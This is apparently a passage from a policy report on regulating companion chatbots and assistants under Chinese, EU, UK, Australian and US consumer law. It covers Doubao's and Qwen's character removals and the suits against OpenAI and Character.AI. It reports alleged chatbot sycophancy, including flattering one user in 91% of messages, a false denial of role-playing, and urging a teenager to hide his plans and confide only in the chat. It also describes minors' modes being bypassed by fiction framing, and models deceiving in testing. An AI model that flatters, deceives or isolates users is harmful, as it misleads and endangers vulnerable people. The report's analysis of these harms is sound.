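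Age prediction avoids asking everyone for a document, but its value depends on its error rates. Colorado's August draft would require companies to report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse. These figures would be useful, but they would miss every minor the company never identified. A company that rarely reviewed its estimates could report very few errors even if its system were poor. Testing the system on people of known age would be more informative, and the draft would also require companies to test their methods and show quantifiable results.

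Even an accurate system might not reduce harm, because teenagers can switch products, as some of the adults interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* did after ChatGPT became more restrictive. A 16-year-old who can no longer talk to a character on Character.AI could ask a general-purpose assistant to play the same character. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to follow teenagers across several products, since a fall in use on one app could just mean they had switched to another.

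## Where do China, the EU, the UK and Australia draw the line?

China's rules on companion chatbots can apply to a general-purpose assistant, because they cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction, however those services are marketed. The EU, the UK and Australia have no equivalent law. Their rules on manipulation, disclosure, personal data and harmful material apply to many companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, but don't regulate most relational behaviour.

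### What counts as sustained emotional interaction in China

Five Chinese government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to a full translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they cover services for the public in China that use AI to imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction, including emotional care, companionship and support.

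The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where these involve no sustained emotional interaction. A work assistant that comforted the same person every evening could therefore lose the exclusion. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes task-oriented applications as excluded without mentioning this condition.

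The definition doesn't mention design or marketing, so it is mainly a behaviour-based test. The study assistant from the comparison of US laws, whose user returns every night to talk about a breakup, would arguably meet it, because the conversations are sustained and emotional and the assistant offers support. Its maker could reply that an assistant with no persona doesn't imitate anyone's personality, though a warm assistant that speaks in the first person may still imitate one. The Measures don't specify how many users must talk to an assistant this way before its maker counts as providing such a service to the public.

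The final rules are narrower than the original proposal. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures (Draft for Comment)* (2025) covered any product that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people. The draft definition didn't include the word "sustained" or the exclusion for work and study tools, so a single sympathetic reply might have brought a product within its scope.

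China's line now depends mostly on the word "sustained". *Changes in Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (Feng Yiran, 2026) reports that Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, called the word the key to telling companionship from productivity tools. In Zhang's example, a tool that quietly adds "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion would break the rules. Zhang also said that nobody has set numerical thresholds for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in.

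Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, raised a more basic problem in an interview for *New AI Anthropomorphism Rules Take Effect* (Song and Wen, 2026). People understand "emotion" differently, so companies can't easily tell how much feeling turns a conversation into emotional interaction. This may become easier, since an official at China's electronics standards institute said in *New Rules on AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Take Effect* (Guo, 2026) that supporting standards and more detailed supervision were the next step.

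The case for accepting this vagueness is that relational harm can build up gradually. *The Extension of Norms in AI Governance*, a 2026 Legal Daily commentary by Chen Zihan, describes Chinese regulation as moving from data to content and now to relationships. A regulator can inspect or delete a single message, but a series of individually lawful messages can add up to emotional manipulation. Chen concludes that regulators must look at a product's design and purpose. The gradual nature of the harm is a good reason to examine whole conversations, but it also makes the definition harder to apply, because no single message shows when a service has crossed the line.

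### What a covered service must do

Two of the general prohibitions deal directly with relational behaviour. A provider may not excessively please users and induce dependence or addiction in a way that damages their real relationships, and it may not use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. It also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. These rules protect adults as well as children, unlike most US limits on such behaviour.

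The Measures require providers to collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact. This requirement goes much further than giving the user a hotline number. Contacting that person could bring help quickly, but it could also expose the user's private conversations to a relative they were trying to avoid.

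Providers must tell every user that they are dealing with an AI, and must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation, it applies to everyone, and dependent users also get a pop-up saying that the content comes from an AI. Providers must also let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to stop them.

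The Measures prohibit offering minors virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships, and parents can't waive the ban. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also take effective steps to identify minors, switch them to a minors' mode and let users appeal if they are wrongly identified as minors. A general-purpose assistant that meets the definition would therefore have to refuse a 16-year-old who asked it to act as an older brother, even though few people would consider that request dangerous.

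The safety assessment matters most for a company that already runs an assistant. A provider must carry one out and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a human-like interaction service or adds such functions to an existing product. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, or once the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, crisis response, hours of use, users' ages, complaints and protections for minors and older people. App stores must check that the provider has completed it.

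So a company can run a question-answering tool without this assessment, but needs one as soon as it adds a feature for building a virtual girlfriend. It is less clear whether a company needs one when it only retrains its model to be warmer or gives it a longer memory, because either change could produce sustained emotional interaction without looking like a new function.

China's fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would matter far more to a large company.

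### Three assistants remove their characters

The companies behind China's largest assistants removed features by the day the Measures took effect. Tencent closed Yuanbao's "agents" on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance announced that Doubao's agents would go offline on 15 July, and Alibaba made a similar announcement about Qwen the next day. Huxiu's *Doubao and Qwen Remove Agents* (2026) puts Doubao's monthly users at 345 million and Qwen's at 166 million.

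An "agent" here is a customised character or tool within the app. On Doubao, a user could set an agent's identity, tone, rules and area of expertise, and each agent kept its own memory, according to IThome's *Doubao Agents to Go Offline on 15 July* (2026). Some agents played lovers or dead relatives, while others helped with practical tasks. The companies removed both kinds, even though the Measures exclude tools without sustained emotional interaction. As of 4 July, Qwen and Yuanbao hadn't told Zhen whether the practical agents would return, according to *Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen Take Agent Features Offline* (2026).

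*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments". Outside experts mostly blamed the new rules. Zhang Linghan thought the platforms had too many user-made agents to check individually, so they closed access to them as a precaution. Xue Jun pointed to the cost of compliance and the vague definition. *Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao Remove Agent Services* (Li, 2026) cites someone who works on content safety, who said the companies had not finished their safety assessments in time.

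The companies also had a business reason for the withdrawals. Doubao had introduced paid features in late June, aimed mainly at office work, while free virtual lovers required computing power and moderation but brought in little money. Given the dates, the Measures very likely influenced the withdrawals, but the dates don't establish how much, or whether the law left the companies any other choice.

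ByteDance kept offering characters in Maoxiang, a separate app for role-play and companionship, and Doubao's notice directed users there. A compliance researcher told Li that the separate app might be a way to isolate the risk. The arrangement also restores something like the product category that the definition avoids, by separating an assistant for work from a relationship app with its own safety checks.

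### What users said on RedNote

In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to the shutdown on RedNote, a Chinese social network also known as Xiaohongshu. They searched for posts published between 10 April and 10 August and found 4,035 with images. A language model judged 1,556 relevant, and the researchers sampled 120 of those from before, during and after the shutdown. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of the sampled posts had disappeared, leaving 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, which the researchers read and coded themselves.

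Many users tried to save their companions by copying chat records and character descriptions to another app or to a model on their own computer. This often failed to bring back the companion they knew. Some rebuilt characters forgot shared events or invented new ones, and others kept the affectionate words but lost the familiar manner. One user said it felt like losing a lover for a second time. Other users were satisfied, including one whose companion still remembered details of their earlier conversations.

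The commenters also disagreed about whom to blame, and some blamed the regulators. Others noted that dedicated companion apps were still running and concluded that Doubao could have kept its agents too. But as one commenter replied, the companion app Maoxiang had different safeguards and was built for role-play, which weakens that inference. Many accepted some regulation but objected to a complete shutdown. One said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable fees if existing relationships could continue.

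Yuan and colleagues caution that their study doesn't show that the Measures caused any particular withdrawal. Users' theories about a company's motives aren't evidence of those motives, and events close together in time may have separate causes. The study also can't be used to estimate how many people were distressed, since upset users had more reason to post and some commenters may never have had an AI companion. Posts from after the shutdown were the most likely to have disappeared (14 of 34 were unavailable), so the study may understate how people adapted later.

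Still, the losses could be severe for individuals. Lengshan RECORD's *My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer* (2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and often works until nearly one in the morning. On their last evening together, Cheng and an AI partner, Ai Rui, were deciding what to have for dinner. Cheng then asked Ai Rui to wait at home, but the message failed to send because the agent no longer existed.

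The Measures offer limited protection against this kind of loss. A provider must announce the end of a service in advance if it can, and must let users copy their chat records. Doubao gave less than two weeks' notice but let users view and save their records until 15 October. Qwen told users to save theirs before the shutdown. The Measures don't require a company to transfer a character in a form another app can use, and the RedNote accounts suggest that even a complete copy may not be enough.

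### Does removing characters remove relational behaviour?

Removing characters probably reduces relational behaviour in the main assistant but doesn't eliminate it. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI Anthropomorphic Services Must Not Cross Red Lines* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, says that agents' long-term memory and character settings can produce sustained emotional interaction. Without an agent menu, users have to set up a relationship themselves, and fewer will do so. New users also no longer see a gallery of ready-made boyfriend characters.

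Even after a company deletes its menu of characters, a user can describe one in an ordinary chat, and a model that remembers earlier conversations may keep playing that character. Users don't always need a character to form a attachment, since some relationships on ChatGPT began with practical tasks. Feng Yiran likewise found that Chinese users had come to confide in conversational tools and see them as companions. Deleting the menu also doesn't retrain the model, so any tendency to flatter users or encourage dependence could remain.

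The Measures could still apply to the main assistant if its ordinary conversations amount to sustained emotional interaction, but it is unclear whether regulators will use them this way. The press investigations below tested companion apps, so they don't show how Doubao or Qwen responds when a lonely user returns to the plain chat window every night. A fair test would compare the assistants' replies in the same series of personal conversations before and after the agents disappeared.

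Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that many users moved from Doubao and Qwen to other chatbots, which began to require identity checks. Some of the alternatives seem worse for a dependent user. Beijing Daily's *How Can Supervision of "AI Companionship" Take Hold?* (2026) tested Xingye just after the Measures took effect and found that the app charged for extras such as a character's "confession" of love or a look at its private notes. The app's label identifying characters as AI was small, grey and hard to see.

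Protection for minors was patchy too. Just before the Measures, *Ten Apps' Minors' Modes Tested on the Eve of the New Rules* (He Xin, 2026) reported that all ten companion apps had a minors' mode, but none fully prevented intimate role-play. Several characters refused to date a child, but agreed when the tester presented the same request as fiction by typing a line of story in which the two had gradually fallen for each other.

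Those tests came before the legal deadline, so they don't measure compliance. Later reporting suggests the problem continued. In August, Beijing News's *One Month of the New AI Companion Rules* (2026) described a student in the last year of middle school who had four accounts on one companion app. Three were adult accounts, which offered mostly romantic stories and had no time limit. One case doesn't show how common this is, but other students could easily copy her method.

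### The EU: manipulation, disclosure and personal data

The EU's AI Act has no category for companion chatbots. It regulates certain practices and uses of AI, and separately regulates the models that many products are built on. Replika and ChatGPT can therefore fall under the same provisions, none of which depends on whether a user has formed a relationship with the chatbot.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and materially distort their behaviour, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans depend on what a system does, and neither requires the developer to have intended the harm.

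The threshold is high, though. An assistant that says it will be lonely when the user logs off may be manipulative, but keeping the user talking for ten more minutes is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if months of similar messages persuaded a depressed user to stop seeing friends. Someone would still have to show that the system's techniques changed the user's decisions, which is difficult when the user was already withdrawing from people.

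Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers both companions and assistants, though makers of text assistants can argue that their products are obviously AI, much as they can in California.

Companionship isn't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which carry much heavier duties on testing and human oversight. The list does include emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A voice companion that inferred a user's mood from tone of voice could qualify, but one that inferred it from typed words would not. The duties for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

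The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They apply to the developer of the model, whatever products other companies build with it. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation among those risks, but it focuses on persuasion aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, so it is a poor fit for one user's growing dependence on an assistant.

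EU institutions have considered going further. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, though those aged 13 to 15 could use them with parental consent. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026, covering matters such as manipulative interfaces and addictive design. Rules of that kind could apply to an assistant that uses guilt to keep people talking, whether or not it is a companion.

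The strongest European action against a companion app so far has been taken under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and found that Replika had no real age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and failing to check users' ages.

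The same authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because it also lacked age checks. Data protection law applied to both products because both processed personal data, so the authority didn't need to classify either one. The drawback is that a company can fix its privacy notice and verify ages without stopping its chatbot from sending messages that beg adults not to leave.

The Replika case affected users in much the same way as the case in China. Luka removed erotic role-play after the Italian order, and Yuan and colleagues cite research in which some users felt that their companion had become someone else. The authority hadn't ordered that change for users around the world. As with Doubao, the company chose how to respond.

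### The UK and Australia: what a chatbot can find or produce

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to a chatbot only if the service has certain functions. The regulator, Ofcom, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers services where users can share chatbots or their output with other users, and AI tools that search several websites or databases. Sites that provide pornographic material, including AI-generated material, also have to keep children out.

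A general-purpose assistant that searches the web can be covered as a search service, while a private companion that only talks to its user, with no sharing, searching or pornography, can fall outside the Act. The test doesn't consider the user's relationship with the chatbot, even though the companion might be far more likely to foster dependence.

In February 2026, the British government announced that it would close this gap by bringing all AI chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would then apply whether or not a chatbot can search. The change would do little about relational behaviour, because it isn't illegal for a chatbot to tell an adult that it loves them or to praise everything they write.

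Australia combines national online safety law with industry codes. Industry bodies draft the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers them. Codes that apply to AI companions and other chatbots took effect in March 2026. They require services to protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check users' ages where the risk is high enough. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

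The codes mainly concern what a chatbot can produce, so they can impose duties on a general-purpose assistant that can generate the restricted material. They don't stop a chatbot from acting as a child's best friend if it avoids that material. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns platforms where people interact with one another. The regulator has paid special attention to companions, though, and in October 2025 it required four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI's maker, to explain how they protect children.

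### The four approaches compared

The table applies each set of rules to the study assistant whose user talks about a breakup every night.

| Place | What brings a chatbot under the rules | Kind of test | Does it cover the study assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Imitating a personality and providing sustained emotional interaction | Mainly behaviour | Arguably |
| EU, notice that it is an AI | Being intended to interact directly with people | Purpose, but very broad | Yes, unless it is obvious that it is an AI |
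| EU, manipulation ban | Manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | Behaviour | Only if it manipulates the user this way |
| UK | User sharing, searching several sites, or pornography | Mainly capability | Only if it has one of these functions |
| Australia | The risk of producing sexual or self-harm material for children | Mainly capability | Probably, with duties that depend on the risk |

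Suppose the assistant told this user, an adult, that friends would never understand the breakup as well as it did. China's Measures would prohibit the remark if it were part of a pattern that induced dependence and damaged the user's friendships. In the EU, a regulator would also have to connect it to significant harm. The UK's Act and Australia's codes would probably not restrict it, even if both applied to the assistant, because the remark is lawful and contains no sexual or self-harm material.

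## What can consumer-protection law do without a companion category?

General consumer-protection law applies to ChatGPT as much as to Replika, and since June 2026 nine states have used it to sue OpenAI. Six of them (Florida, Arizona, Arkansas, Kansas, Montana and West Virginia) were not among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws in September. The other three, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have such laws, but they don't take effect until 2027.

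Consumer-protection law works best against false claims about safety. It can also cover a chatbot's relational behaviour, but a state usually has to prove that the behaviour caused real harm. The lawsuits are too recent to show what proof the courts will accept.

### What a state has to prove

*Unfair or deceptive practices law* is consumer-protection law that applies to any product and names no category of chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal version, and every state has its own. Florida's version covers anyone who advertises, offers or provides "any good or service", so a court there doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion. Florida argues that even free accounts count, because users give their data in exchange. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* points out that privacy and data security laws have no exemption for AI either.

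In Florida, deception means a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead. Federal law also requires the misleading point to be material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does. If a company aims a practice at children, the FTC asks how an ordinary child would understand it. This matters when a chatbot claims to have feelings, because a child may believe it when an adult wouldn't.

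A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under the federal test, which Florida also relies on, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

If the maker of the study assistant advertises it as safe for teenagers when the company's own tests show that it often ignores talk of suicide, a state has a fairly simple deception case, which it can bring even if nobody has died.

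Suppose the assistant tells an adult user that friends will never understand the breakup as well as it does. A deception claim is awkward because the user knows the remark comes from software. An unfairness claim fits better, but the injury is hard to prove. Since 1980, FTC policy has held that emotional impact alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, while lost money and damage to health do. The company could also reply that the user was free to close the app and that many people find such conversations comforting. Forum posts about AI partners describe many benefits, which a court would have to weigh.

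The FTC and state attorneys general can sue, and consumers can sue under most state laws but not under the federal one. Courts can order a company to stop a practice and, in many cases, to repay customers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier order, but states often can. Florida's maximum is $10,000 per willful violation, which includes conduct the company should have known was unfair or deceptive. If each of a million users counted as one violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. No court is likely to go that far, but the possibility gives a state far more leverage over a large company than New York's companion law does with its cap of $15,000 a day.

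### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, and the first four rely on the state's unfair and deceptive practices act. The rest include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida probably added them partly because the act doesn't apply to claims for personal injury or death, the gravest harms the complaint describes. The state still has to prove its allegations.

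Several of the complaint's allegations concern relational behaviour. The state accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to act like a friend and to mimic empathy so that it replaces human friends, allies or even romantic partners. It also objects to ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default and which it says simulates a "personal" connection. It argues that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions.

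The broadest of these claims is that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics when it uses first-person pronouns and emotive language. If that counted as deception, almost every chatbot would be illegal, since nearly all use "I". The claim is weak for adults, who mostly know they are talking to software, but stronger for young children. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

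The complaint also treats sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to draw people into deeper conversations. OpenAI has described the flattery in its April 2025 update as unintended. Intent has limited legal importance here, because a practice can be unfair without being deliberate, and for penalties it is enough that OpenAI should have known.

Allan Brooks's case fits consumer law best. Brooks, who never finished high school, came to believe over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one at once. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. If the account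 is accurate, ChatGPT made a false statement and Brooks made a purchase and lost money, so a court could find deception without deciding whether he had a relationship with ChatGPT.

The allegations about safety claims are more conventional. Florida cites OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and its description of safety as core to its mission. The statement about teenagers gives Florida the stronger claim, because a court can compare it with how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Courts often dismiss lofty mission language as too vague to mislead anyone.

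Other allegations concern dangerous advice and have little to do with attachment. The complaint describes a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine two drugs. It also alleges that the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT about his gun and about when the student union was busiest. A search engine that gave the same answers would raise similar concerns.

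Florida wants penalties, damages and an injunction against the practices it describes, including the claims to human characteristics. It also asks the court to require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by citing its protections for minors, age prediction and tools for parents. Florida objects in its complaint that ChatGPT has no way to verify ages and that linking a parent's account is voluntary. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI can predict a user's age without verifying it.

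### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The states coordinated their cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common.

These suits combine the same three kinds of allegation. On relational behaviour, the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said ChatGPT was "pretending to be their fake friend". Arizona alleges more specifically that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI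 saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). New York's law on chatbots and minors will ban encouraging that kind of secrecy from January. Arizona has no such law, so it has to argue that encouraging secrecy is unfair or deceptive.

Nebraska is suing OpenAI "for Deceiving Nebraskans about the Safety of ChatGPT", according to a headline in the Nebraska Attorney General's *Archived News*. The alleged dangerous advice includes bad medical advice and help with planning violent attacks. The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

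OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. It also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are fair evidence that most teenagers don't treat ChatGPT as a friend, but they don't resolve the states' main concern. A small number of teenagers could still be spending hours a day on it, and someone who started with homework can end up confiding in it, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

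More suits may follow. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that another group of states was investigating the company. New York and California lead that group, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, and New York's subpoena covers advertising, health data, minors, older people and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. Both states already had companion chatbot laws in force, so their attorneys general evidently see a use for general consumer-protection law as well.

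Attorneys general had ignored the distinction between companions and assistants for some time before they sued. In August 2025, 44 of them warned twelve companies about sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists the companies, which include the makers of the companion apps Replika, Chai and Nomi as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a letter that December, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General helped to lead, attorneys general asked a similar group of companies for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letters weren't binding, but they put the companies on notice, which could help a state argue later that a violation was willful.

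### The FTC's two inquiries

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Character.AI's maker, but also to OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from engagement and develop their characters. It defined its subject by what chatbots do, so it could include general-purpose assistants without having to classify them.

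The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies often take years. The agency doesn't appear to have published findings from this one or brought a case that resulted from it.

The FTC's 2026 investigation is a separate matter, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it concerns companionship. The agency opened it over the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, links the subpoenas to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. The FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Some of the marketing material might be relevant to emotional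 dependence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known private case against a general-purpose assistant is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. It combines product liability, negligence and wrongful death with a claim under California's unfair competition law. The parents couldn't rely on SB 243 because it took effect only in 2026.

The complaint, which Florida's complaint quotes at length, describes dangerous advice and relational behaviour in the same conversations. It alleges that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to hide it and offered the chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the logs match this account, they would be strong evidence that an assistant can isolate a user even if it isn't sold as a companion.

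OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents reply that a product which recommends a crisis line and then discusses methods of suicide isn't safe. A jury might have to decide whether he would have died without ChatGPT, which is very hard to establish for someone who was already in distress.

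The case was apparently still pending in autumn 2026, with no reported verdict. Many others have followed. The legal news service MLex lists seven of them together, which also combine claims about deaths with product liability and consumer-protection claims. Florida's complaint relies heavily on suits like these, which makes the body of evidence look larger than it is, because a state repeating an allegation doesn't make it more certain.

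The Raines also asked for changes to ChatGPT, including age verification, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and independent audits. A court that granted all of this would impose much of what a companion chatbot statute contains, but only on one company.

### Character.AI and its bankruptcy

States used the same general laws against Character.AI, whose product any of the companion statutes would cover. In August 2025, Texas opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026, alleging that it had presented its chatbots as safe for children while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template other states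 can adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. The October suits against OpenAI suggest that the approach transfers easily to a general-purpose assistant.

Families had sued too, most prominently Sewell Setzer's mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. US bankruptcy law generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, but a state can continue a case that enforces consumer-protection law. Kentucky could therefore still seek an injunction or ask a court to set a penalty. To collect the penalty, though, a state has to file a claim in the bankruptcy alongside the company's other creditors.

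There may be little money to collect. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, pending court approval. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Penalties and damages deter a company only if it expects to be around to pay them, so they deter a struggling companion app less than they deter OpenAI.

According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general also tried to stop Character.AI from selling users' chats in its bankruptcy. For many people, those chats include sexual fantasies or accounts of wanting to die. Character.AI says the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who confided in a character therefore can't count on their conversations staying with Character.AI.

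### Where the general law falls short

States tend to enforce general consumer-protection law late. Florida sued more than a year after the update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, and after most of the deaths in its complaint. The law allows a state to sue earlier, because a practice only has to be *likely* to mislead people to count as deceptive. But attorneys general learn about most problems from grieving families and journalists, because general consumer law doesn't require companies to report what their chatbots do.

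Proving causation will be difficult, particularly for emotional dependence. Florida cites the link between heavy use and loneliness in the month-long ChatGPT trial, but that link is only a correlation, and OpenAI could cite the trial's randomised comparisons in its defence. The complaint also relies on a study of teenagers' own posts about overusing chatbots. The study shows that some teenagers worry about dependence, but not how many are dependent or whether the chatbot caused it. A state can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over false safety claims, but that approach is of little use against a company that makes no such claims.

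Results will probably vary by state because nine courts will apply nine statutes. Similar allegations could succeed in Iowa and fail in Kansas. OpenAI has said it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position serves its interests as a company facing nine lawsuits, but it is also a reasonable criticism of making rules through lawsuits.

Settlements don't solve this problem. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that the measures didn't apply to the rest of the industry, although Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A settlement with OpenAI could change how the most popular assistant behaves, and other companies might make the same change to avoid being sued. But a settlement binds only those who sign it, and it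 usually leaves open whether the original conduct was illegal.

### What a specific statute adds

A companion chatbot law sets requirements that companies must meet before anyone is hurt. In a state that requires a crisis protocol, the attorney general can act against a company that has none, without proving that the lack of one caused a death. Checking whether an assistant shows a notice every three hours is also much easier than judging whether its overall design is unfair. The annual reports that some of these laws require would give regulators at least a little information about conversations they can't see.

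A specific statute can also give the general law clearer content, so that a state need not rely only on a broad idea of unfairness. In one count of its complaint, Florida argues that OpenAI broke the federal rule on children's data, which requires parental consent for children under 13, and that breaking this rule is automatically an unfair practice under Florida law. A legislature could do the same for relational behaviour by declaring, for example, that using guilt to keep someone in a conversation is an unfair practice. The state would then have to prove only that the assistant did it.

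Few states have a law that specifically bars an assistant from pleading with an adult not to log off. In most states, an attorney general who objected to the pleading would have to rely on general consumer-protection law and show that the pleading misled the user about something important or caused a substantial injury.

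## Could Congress or the courts narrow the state rules?

Congress could override the state chatbot laws, but most of the bills that advanced in 2026 would leave stricter state laws in place. The courts are a more immediate threat. New York's limits on what a chatbot may tell children are vulnerable to a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. A requirement to give a plain notice that a chatbot is an AI would probably survive one.

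### What the federal bills would do

Under the US Constitution, federal law displaces conflicting state law, a principle called *pre-emption*. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. If a statute leaves this open, courts look for a conflict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts find a conflict when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

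None of the main chatbot bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Latest reported stage | Would it cover a general-purpose assistant? | Would stricter state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act (House) | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 | Probably | Yes |
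| GUARD Act (Senate) | Out of the Judiciary Committee on 11 May | Yes for notices; the ban on minors depends on behaviour | Yes |
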